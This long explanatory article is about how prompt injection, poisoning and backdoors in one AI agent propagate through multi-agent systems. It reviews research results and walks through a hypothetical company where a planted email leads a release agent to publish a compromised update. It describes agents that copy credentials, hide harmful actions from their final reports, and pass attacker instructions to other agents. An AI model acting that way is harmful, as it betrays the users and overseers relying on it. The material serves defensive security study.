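# How one manipulated AI model can affect the systems that depend on it

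## What does it mean for a model to be compromised, and who depends on it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. As a chatbot, it answers a person's question and then stops. Developers now also build models into agents, which repeatedly choose actions and use tools to reach a goal, such as sorting a mailbox or changing a computer program. A model is compromised when someone without authority steers it, either directly or through content they have planted for it. A downstream system is anything that acts on the model's output, whether another agent, an ordinary program, a person or a later model. An attacker can mislead a downstream system through the compromised model's output alone, without ever accessing that system.

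According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), agents of this kind arrived between mid-2023 and mid-2024, when applications such as Auto-GPT let a model plan tasks, recall earlier work from a long-term memory, browse the web, run code and send emails. One model controlled everything in those systems, but newer ones often divide the work among several agents.

### How an agent works

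A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the coding agent made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, builds this context. The agent program first joins the user's request to some standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the agent program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the text to the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of rounds.

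The result of every tool call becomes part of the input to the next decision. If the tool fetched a web page, the page's words join the user's request in that input, and they normally stay there because each new query includes the earlier history. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on somebody's machine.

The context has a size limit, and a new session starts with an empty one. Agents therefore keep persistent state, which includes memory, notes, configuration files and skills (stored procedures that the agent loads for later tasks). According to documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its coding agent Claude Code starts every conversation by loading instruction files written by people and notes written by the model. The documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". The model usually follows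 them, but nothing outside the model compels it to, so a user who wants to be certain that an action is blocked has to install a separate check. Users of Claude Code once had to tell it what to remember. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the model now saves memories by itself, so the agent writes some of its own future instructions.

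Large tasks often go to more than one agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an arrangement called orchestrator and workers, in which a central model splits up a task, hands the parts to other models and combines their results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* estimates that a worker may process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator does not receive the pages behind the summary, so it has little chance of detecting that a worker read something hostile.

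In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe four ways one agent affects another. Messages carry influence between agents, and shared state preserves it after the exchange ends. Group decisions combine the agents' separate outputs, for instance by a vote. Delegation hands over authority, such as the right to use a tool or a password, so bad text can lead to an action that the text's author had no permission to take.

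### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software keeps commands separate from data. In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but programmers have a reliable way to prevent this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation. The model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, so it has to infer whether a given sentence in the sequence is an instruction or a piece of evidence.

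In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This is called prompt injection, which happens when a model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. Security specialists call this case indirect because the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote text that the system later processed.

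Developers try to mark the difference with labels. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). Agents commonly use another label for tool results, which the model should consider but not obey. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard boundary.

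*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence on why prompt injection works. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model attributes to a piece of text. They trained them on identical text under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. On injected text, however, the classifiers detected the role that the text imitated rather than the one on its label. Apparently, the model represents text that sounds like the user in much the same way as text labelled as the user's. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

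Ye and colleagues think that today's defences mostly recognise attacks resembling those seen in training. That would explain why, in earlier tests they cite, models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks failed almost every time against people who adapted their attacks. David C suspects that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness from models of this design. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. On this view, the worst case depends on what the model is allowed to do, and could range from a bad score if it only rates CVs to an unauthorised payment if it has access to a payment system.

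### How a model comes to be manipulated

Prompt injection manipulates a model through what it reads while it is running. The model itself does not change, and if nothing saves the malicious text, its influence ends with the session. The text can arrive by email or from a web page, or an attacker can plant it in a company's document store, where an agent may later look it up. Planting it there is one form of poisoning, which means putting false or malicious material in data that a model will learn from or retrieve.

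Poisoning the training data happens earlier and changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. It may produce a general bias or a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. Backdoors are hard to test for. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the condition may not arise until after thousands of sessions, and may never arise during evaluation. An audit of the agent's memory would not find the backdoor either, because the attacker stored nothing there.

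An attacker can also alter the system directly, by changing the weights, the instruction files, the skills or the descriptions of tools. This requires access, which suppliers have because a company that downloads a model or installs an extension accepts whatever the publisher put in it. An agent with permission to edit its own files also has access, so an attacker who can only influence what the agent reads may still be able to change the system, by using a prompt injection to make the agent rewrite its standing instructions.

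According to the OECD's summary, the official American taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also covers poisoning, supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, and the security of agents. Chu adds a classification by when a planted payload takes effect, which may be within a single query, later in the same session, in a future session, or at no predictable time. The longer the delay, the harder it is to connect the harm with its cause, since no one session contains both.

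### Compromise, error and misalignment

Suppose the recruiter's model recommends a weak candidate. It may have misread the dates of employment, which is an ordinary error. It may have followed the hidden line in the CV, which is a compromise. Or its training may have left it with a tendency that nobody planted, such as recommending candidates the recruiter already seems to like. This is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, even though no outsider is steering it.

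Reviews of the field draw these lines in different places. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) separates defects that an agent inherits from its model, such as bias and invented facts, from risks that arise when it interacts with the outside world. Yang and colleagues want an explicit boundary, under which a change in accuracy or behaviour counts as a security failure only if it violates a property that the system was supposed to protect. By that test, the bad recommendation is a security failure if the recruiter's system was meant to prevent candidates from influencing their own scores and one of them did. Chu is more inclusive and counts the slow drift of an agent in biased surroundings as a type of attack, even when there is no planted payload. If compromise requires someone to steer the model, this drift doesn't count as compromise.

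The repair depends on whether a bad recommendation came from a compromise, misalignment or an ordinary mistake. After a compromise, someone has to find and remove what was planted, such as a line in a CV or an entry in a notes file, and perhaps shut out whoever planted it. With misalignment there is nothing planted to remove, and better access controls would do little against an ordinary mistake. A recruiter reading the recommendation can't tell which of the three caused it, because it looks the same in each case.

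### What depends on the output

The person asking is usually the one who depends on a chatbot's output, but more people and systems depend on an agent's. Other agents treat its messages as requests or facts. Ordinary programs execute its output without evaluating it, such as when a server runs code the agent wrote. People approve its proposals, often based on its own summary. The agent itself reads its old notes in later sessions, and developers may train a new model on its output.

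Chu argues that securing an agent is a different kind of problem from securing a chatbot without memory, which takes one input and gives one output, so that filters at both ends cover it. Filters are less reliable than this suggests, because an attack can be worded in endless ways, as David C notes of attempts to block known phrases. The comparison otherwise holds. A chatbot that accepts a false premise gives one bad answer, which somebody may catch. When an agent plans, the premise affects every later step, and each step may be a permitted action that looks harmless by itself. Memory lets the premise outlast the session. An agent that can modify its own instructions, skills or code may build the premise into them, and removing the document that introduced it then doesn't fix the problem.

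It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Chu presents three cases as "production incidents", including a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory, but describes each as something that can happen and gives no date or victim. Slower and more distributed attacks have also received little research. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system attacked and by delay, and only 9 of the 144 resulting classifications concerned long-delayed attacks on coordination between agents, the supply chain or governance. The figure is rough because one person did the sorting.

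### An example with four agents

A hypothetical company illustrates the dependencies. It sells a program to the public and runs four agents. The mail agent answers customers. The planning agent, or orchestrator, turns requests into tasks for the others. The coding agent changes the program, and the release agent publishes new versions. All four read from and write to one shared notes file so they don't have to ask each other for background.

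| Agent | Reads | Writes to | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Incoming mail from anyone; notes file | Notes file | Send replies to customers |
| Planning agent | Requests from staff; notes file | Task list; notes file | Assign tasks to the other three |
| Coding agent | Its tasks; source code; notes file | Source code; notes file | Run code on a test machine |
| Release agent | Its tasks; source code; notes file | Download server; notes file | Publish software to every customer |

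Each agent also has a private folder of skills, which only that agent can change. No person has to approve a release. The company keeps records of all the agents' work and intends to use them to train the agents' successors.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start, and all four exist at the company. A stranger can send an email. An employee with a legitimate login can give the planning agent a dishonest request. Whoever supplied the coding agent's model may control that agent from within, and whoever administers the server can edit the notes file directly.

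The stranger is in the weakest position, and in theory the company has guarded against them. David C advises against giving privileged tools to a model that reads mail from outsiders, and the mail agent cannot touch the source code or publish anything. But it can write to the notes file, and the release agent reads that file before publishing, even though it never opens an email itself.

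## How do planning and reflection carry one manipulated input through a model's work?

A planted sentence has to change what one model does before it can affect anything else. At the hypothetical company, the coding agent is the clearest example because its tasks take many steps. Suppose staff ask it to find out why the program crashes when customers upload large files. The source code includes a library written by outsiders, one of whom has planted a comment in it falsely claiming that the program's virus check is obsolete and causes crashes. Nothing else the agent has read contradicts this claim.

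### From a false premise to a finished report

The agent starts by writing a plan, which includes removing the virus check because the agent has read the comment. The plan determines which tools it uses next, so it opens and edits the file containing the check, when it could have been measuring how much memory an upload takes. It then runs the program's tests, and one fails because the program now accepts an infected file. The agent would probably have treated this as a warning if it hadn't read the comment, but it takes the test for a leftover from an obsolete check and deletes it. It also finds and fixes the real bug. Its final report lists a fixed crash, the removal of an obsolete component and updated tests. Large uploads now work, so the staff have little reason to doubt the rest of the report.

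Agents behave much like this in experiments. In *INFUSE* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues gave 19 models long computing tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, and planted instructions in files and program output the agents would encounter. In 26,220 runs without defences, the attack succeeded 19.6% of the time for the average model, according to a model acting as judge. The figure was 15.4% when measured by automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a changed password. For GPT-5 the judge's figure was 26.3%, and the transcripts suggest that it often mistook planted instructions for preliminary steps the task required. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would rarely have noticed anything.

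In one transcript, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to remove weak cryptography from a program. Text planted in the output of its first command described an extra security step as required. The agent repeated the requirement in its own reasoning, copied the machine's cloud credentials into a project file and then resumed its original task. Planted text also led some agents to give up, because they believed an invented business rule or a false report of a missing file. That is enough for an attacker who only wants the work to fail.

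The final report matters because it is often all the user reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. One assistant, asked to look for urgent emails, marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are upper limits for a single exchange.

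Taking the harmful action and concealing it were partly separate failures. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action, its final message also met the judge's criteria for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Opus 4.5.

### Why a model is a weak check on its own work

Developers often have an agent review its work before it finishes. In the upload example, the reviewing model would read the planted comment again, along with the plan based on it and the remaining tests. The agent has already deleted the test that contradicted the comment. The model is likely to believe the comment for the same reasons as before, and it now has less evidence against it.

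Models also tend to overlook errors in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and kept everything else identical. If a model corrects the error in the first case but not in the second, it has the knowledge and fails to apply it. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

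On average, 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning were 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own answer than from the same error made by the user. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, at 41.4%.

This may also affect planted text, because the comment in the library starts out as someone else's words but becomes part of the model's own output once the agent restates it in a plan. This is an inference, since Tsui mainly tested arithmetic and logic mistakes that the models had not made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

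Tsui traces the blind spot to the training data for ordinary assistants, which contains almost no examples of someone correcting themselves halfway through an answer. Training on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced the gap by 76%, and just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the methods that improve self-correction do not explain why producing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

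So a review can help if something prompts the model to reconsider. Nguyen and colleagues tested this against planted text by telling agents, at the start and after every observation, to follow only the user's original instruction. On selected tasks where attacks usually worked, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. It also made one model, Gemma-3-12B, noticeably worse at completing its tasks.

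A review should help more if it uses evidence that the author lacked or could not alter. A reviewer who sees only the staff's request and the list of changes, without the library's comment, has good reason to ask why fixing a crash meant removing the virus check. A test that the agent cannot delete will fail whatever the agent has concluded. Using a different model as the reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks in their collection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models.

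### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of adopting planted content at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets through 200 steps safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance that it adopts the content somewhere is therefore about 87%. In general, for a chance *p* at each of *L* steps, it is

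1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

A review that catches half of the cases reduces *p* to 0.5%, and the result over 200 steps to about 63%.

| Steps | No review | Review catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |
| 400 | 98% | 87% |

Such a review lets the agent run only about twice as long at the same risk. To keep the risk over 200 steps below 5%, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 3,900.

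Real steps are not independent, however. Many involve no outside material and carry almost no risk. Others expose the same model to the same text, and a model that ignored a sentence at step 10 will probably ignore it at step 11. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. They are lower probably because the model is weak against some attacks and resists others however often they are repeated. The same reasoning applies to steps in one task, although these figures count an attacker's attempts.

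Dependence can also make things worse. Once an agent has accepted a premise, the premise stays in its context and makes related mistakes more likely, as with the deleted test. Repeated reviews by the same model will tend to miss the same cases, so a second review may catch far fewer than half of the cases that got past the first.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models which normally take more steps were compromised more often (a correlation of about 0.5), but for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised than shorter ones. The experiments therefore don't show that length alone is to blame. The formula shows why a 1% risk is not negligible, but it can't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

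### Does more reasoning make a model harder to manipulate?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. According to *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), this ought to help because a model with time to reason should compare a command hidden in a document with its actual instructions, recognise that the command doesn't belong there and reject it.

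The first substantial evidence came from OpenAI in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two early models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned and how much effort went into attacking them. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page on which the researchers had planted instructions to output a certain word instead. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, which took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

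More reasoning didn't always help. When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke them. Other attacks worked by getting the model to reason less. More fundamentally, the researchers say, extra reasoning helps a model apply its rules but doesn't give it the ability to separate instructions from data. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that models often lack that ability.

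In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on smaller models that anyone can download. Each item contained a main instruction, some data and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. The prompts told the models to ignore any instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The researchers think longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the models time to notice and apply the prompt's instruction to ignore such text.

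They found the opposite when a model could use tools while it was still reasoning. A Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when it reasoned for 8,000. The tools were simulated, so this result is preliminary. It is still plausible, because longer reasoning gives a model more time to recognise a planted instruction but also, if it can act while reasoning, more chances to follow one. Agents that alternate between reasoning and acting are in this position.

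Other results are similarly mixed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning switched on and 35% with it off, a modest benefit measured on only one model. They planned to compare the two settings more widely in later rounds, and Gray Swan has held several since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported on a study of jailbreaks in which the success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning. In a jailbreak, users try to get round a model's rules, which is different from an attack through planted text, but the study shows that longer reasoning doesn't always protect a model.

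*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain some of the disagreement. It proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked material resembles what the model saw in training, so models that already resist attacks well gain more than less resistant ones. If that is right, reasoning adds to good training but can't replace it.

Recent models resist prompt injection much better, at least according to their developers' figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to reasoning and how much to training.

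### Attacks on the reasoning itself

A model reads its own reasoning as it works, so an attacker could target that reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models were less robust than smaller ones when researchers inserted short irrelevant thoughts into their reasoning. An attacker may not need access to the reasoning itself. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) that agents followed planted text in up to 50% of cases when it resembled their own reasoning, but never when it was written as an ordinary request with the same goal.

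In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Zhou, Wu and colleagues compared this kind of interference with others. They built a system of agents that answered questions about pictures, and attacked it at three layers: perception (the picture or question), communication (the agents' exchanges and shared memory) and reasoning (the agents' instructions, tools and intermediate steps). An attack succeeded if it made the system fail on a question that it normally answered correctly. Attacks on reasoning had the highest average success rate for all five models and all three ways of organising the work. With GPT-4o in the most vulnerable arrangement, the averages were 42.0% for perception, 42.9% for communication and 51.9% for reasoning.

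The most successful single attack altered the agents' intermediate steps. On a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it succeeded 78.3% of the time when the agents alternated between reasoning and acting with no separate check. The rate fell when the agents reflected on their own attempts, but was still 61.7%. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was slightly lower for agents that made a full plan first (48.7%) than for agents that reflected (52.2%). Most of the models are now old, and an attacker who can rewrite an agent's intermediate steps has far more access than a stranger who sends an email. The study is therefore better evidence of how much damage corrupted reasoning does than of how easily an outsider can corrupt it.

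### What changes when an agent works alone

Someone who leaves an agent to work for 200 steps may read only the message at the end, so a false premise can go unnoticed for the whole run. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agent programs show a record of the tools used, but that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect in practice. In a longer run, the agent may also take in more outside material and base more decisions on a premise before anyone looks at it.

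It is less clear whether a wider choice of actions makes an agent easier to manipulate. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. But in the public competition, attacks succeeded less often against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) than against agents with specialised tools (4.8%). Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 cases in which an attack had worked on an agent free to run any command, this time using Claude Code and Codex, which offer more structured tools. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since attacks often fail when repeated on the same model.

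A wider choice of actions more certainly increases the harm a successful attack can do. The company's coding agent can run programs only on a test machine, which limits the immediate damage. But it can change any part of the source code. If it removes the virus check, the release agent will publish that version to every customer without a person approving it first.

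## How does a compromise pass from one agent to another?

At the hypothetical company, the agent that reads strangers' mail can't publish software. A separate agent does that, and it doesn't read mail. But the agents exchange text, and a stranger can influence a model through text alone. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack "agent cascading injection" when it enters through one agent and then compromises others that trust that agent's output. Each passage from one agent to the next is called a hop.

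### How a message becomes an action

A compromise can pass from one agent to another through their normal communication, without an attacker breaking into the second one. When an agent finishes its turn, the surrounding program puts the agent's output into another agent's context. An orchestrator's output may reach a worker as a task, in the position where a user's request would appear in a chatbot's context.

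A worker agent has good reason to treat the orchestrator's messages differently from a web page. Developers train models to consider what a web page contains without obeying it, but a worker's job is to carry out the orchestrator's tasks. If it questioned every task, the system would get little done. It also can't tell whether the orchestrator set a task because staff asked for it or because the orchestrator had read something hostile. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks between agents work mainly by exploiting this trust, so the messages often lack the odd features that reveal an outsider's injection, and some look just like normal work.

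The receiver then acts with its own permissions, which may be much wider than those of whoever started the chain. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write there. Similarly, a server that receives a request from the release agent can confirm that the agent may publish software, but it can't tell who originated the request.

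### One email, four agents

Suppose an attacker posing as a customer writes to the company. The attacker claims that the program's updates have stopped working because the supplier of one component has moved its files to a new server, and gives the address of a server that the attacker controls.

The mail agent thanks the customer and writes in the shared notes file that updates are failing because the component has moved, and includes the address. Later, staff ask the planning agent to deal with outstanding customer problems. It finds the note and tells the coding agent to change the address from which the program downloads the component. The coding agent edits one line and runs the tests, which pass because the stranger's server is, for now, supplying a good copy. The planning agent then asks the release agent to publish the new version. The release agent checks the notes file, where the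 change appears to solve a known problem, and sends the new version to every customer, after which the stranger can replace the component with anything.

| Agent | Apparent source of the address | What the agent contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | A customer's email | An entry in the company's own notes |
| Planning agent | The company's notes | A task from the orchestrator |
| Coding agent | A task from the orchestrator | A change to the source code |
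| Release agent | A tested change that solves a known problem | Publication to every customer |

All four agents did things they had permission to do. The stranger never gained the right to publish software and didn't need it, because the release agent used its own. The email made a false claim, which the planning agent turned into an instruction as part of its normal job, so the email didn't have to contain a command.

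When the mail agent wrote its note, it left out the address's provenance, meaning the record of where the address came from and who could have altered it. If the note had attributed the address to an unknown customer, the planning agent might have asked an employee to confirm it. The coding agent could also have looked for an announcement from the supplier. The attack can therefore fail at each hop. But only the mail agent saw who had sent the message, and it had the least reason to check a download address.

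### Copied text and restated text

The mail agent restated the stranger's claim in its own words. If the company's software instead saved every incoming email in full to the notes file, the other three agents would read the stranger's exact words. A stranger could then address a sentence to the release agent, even if the mail agent did not believe the email. The same applies to systems in which all the agents read one shared transcript.

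The best-known early demonstrations also relied on exact text, but the models copied it themselves. In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm named after the one that spread across the internet in 1988. They wrote an email that caused an AI email assistant to repeat the planted text in its own messages, so that the next recipient's assistant would read it too. In their test set-up, the worm sent spam and leaked personal data. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that planted text could also spread among the agents of a single system. Each infected agent followed the instruction and passed it on, even when the agents could not see all of each other's messages.

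Exact copying works for an attacker only if the text passes through every agent's output intact. An agent that summarises or rewords it may break the chain, and a filter can look for a passage that keeps turning up. When an agent restates a claim in its own words, there is no fixed passage to find. The attacker has to persuade the agent that restates the claim and loses control over the wording that later agents see, but those agents receive the claim in a message from a fellow agent, written in that agent's style.

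This probably affects which attacks get past a summary. A worker that condenses tens of thousands of tokens to a page is likely to drop a stray command unrelated to its task. But a false statement about the task is the kind of information a summary should include. For example, any competent summary of that email would include the stranger's download address.

### When agents refuse and the system complies

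Triedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that a system of careful agents is not necessarily careful itself. They built systems with several published multi-agent frameworks and gave them ordinary tasks that involved untrusted material, such as web pages and files. Some of this material was designed to make the system run an attacker's code on the user's machine, which is one of the most serious results a computer attack can have. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the set-up.

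These attacks worked even where individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused to perform harmful actions, because a refusal covers only what one agent does. An agent that reads a web page may decline to follow the instructions on it and still describe them in its report. The orchestrator treats the report as information about the task and uses it to decide which agent should act next. The agent that runs code then gets an ordinary request from the orchestrator, without the page that would have given it reason for suspicion. Triedman and colleagues call attacks on these decisions control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agent acts next and on what.

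*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, accompanied a set of working demonstrations of the same problem. In one, an AI research assistant fetches a malicious web page, and the attacker can then run code on the user's computer. Trail of Bits intended the demonstrations to illustrate principles, so it doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed.

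GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models ignore planted text much more reliably. But better scores for single models don't show whether systems built from them are safer too, since the systems in the experiment failed in cases where the single agents had passed. Repeating the experiment with current models, and scoring the agents and the whole system on the same attacks, would answer that question.

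*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on teams of robots, mostly in simulation. A language model controlled each robot, and the robots coordinated by sending each other messages as they patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted dangerous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot. Over several rounds, the attacker won that robot's trust and got it to adopt an invented coordination procedure, which it then passed on to the others.

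The researchers tested GPT-5.1, the most recent model in the study, in the warehouse. It scored 100 out of 100 for security when they gave the entry robot a set of known malicious prompts. In the team attack, however, it scored 0.62 for infectiousness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack took an average of 4.4 rounds. GPT-4o scored 91.2 for security and 0.76 for infectiousness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest infectiousness, at 0.90, and a security score of only 65.3.

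An infectiousness of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the robots became infected. For each robot other than the entry robot, the researchers calculated

weighted violations the robot committed ÷ weighted violations it could have committed,

and then took the average. A violation in the warehouse was, for example, crossing the boundary of an assigned zone. They gave a violation more weight if it resulted from a message that had passed through several robots, and less if the entry robot had caused it directly. Since this discount can only lower the score, the other robots must have committed at least 62% of the violations open to them on average, counting more serious stages of the attack according to their weight.

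The figures of 100 and 0.62 come from different attacks, which makes the contrast between them less damning. The security test used a list of known prompts, while the team attack built up trust over several rounds. GPT-5.1 did not withstand the team attack even as the entry robot, and carried out 77% of the attacker's inputs that it accepted. Huang and colleagues did not try this gradual approach on every robot separately, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the messages between robots and how much from a more skilful attack.

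The log of unsafe events is better evidence that the messages mattered. Of 832 events, the entry robot triggered 320 directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the influence had travelled at least three hops, and in 10.3% at least five. An attacker with access to one robot could affect robots that had never exchanged a message with it.

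### What one bad agent can do

An and colleagues built the ACIArena benchmark to compare existing multi-agent systems under the same attacks. They combined tasks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine with 28 attacks to make 1,356 test cases. In each case, the attacker corrupted a single agent through its inputs, its standing instructions or the messages it sent. The attacker's goal was to make the system do something else (hijacking), fail at its task (disruption) or reveal a secret such as an access key (exfiltration). The researchers judged success by the system's final answer, so the corruption had to get past any agents between the corrupted one and that answer.

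The results for programming, with the small model GPT-4o-mini controlling every agent, were as follows.

| System | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
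| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

CAMEL looks the safest, but it solved only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody was attacking it. An and colleagues think it often failed to follow the planted instructions for the same reason it failed to follow the user's. LLM Debate did not expose a lone dishonest participant, at least in programming, even though its agents propose answers and criticise each other's.

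Hijacking succeeded far more often in programming than in any other subject. In mathematics, it succeeded only 7% to 28% of the time. An extra line in a long program can be hard to notice and will do something when the program runs, while an extra line in a mathematical argument looks out of place and usually has no effect. The programming figures are the relevant ones for a company whose agents write software.

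Guarding only the agent that seems most exposed would not protect a company, because the most dangerous agent to corrupt can depend on the attacker's goal. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, it was the critic for hijacking the system, the agent that specified the task for disrupting it, and the assistant for stealing a secret.

The benchmark favours the attacker in some respects. An automatic procedure tried variants of the attacks on the systems and kept those that did the most harm while still resembling normal text. The corrupted inputs included an agent's instructions, memory and tool descriptions, which an outsider usually can't edit. An and colleagues tested only older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) and cite cost as the reason for leaving out GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Of the three, GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to attack overall, and the more capable models did worse against disruption.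 Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that a more capable model automatically makes a team safer.

A detector trained to recognise injected prompts was little use on messages between agents. In AutoGen, hijacking succeeded 93% of the time without the detector and 96% with it. Repeating the user's task to the agents in MetaGPT cut the success rate of hijacking from 79% to 10%, but raised that of exfiltration from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues suggest that exfiltration attacks hide the theft inside the legitimate task, so a reminder of the task reinforces both.

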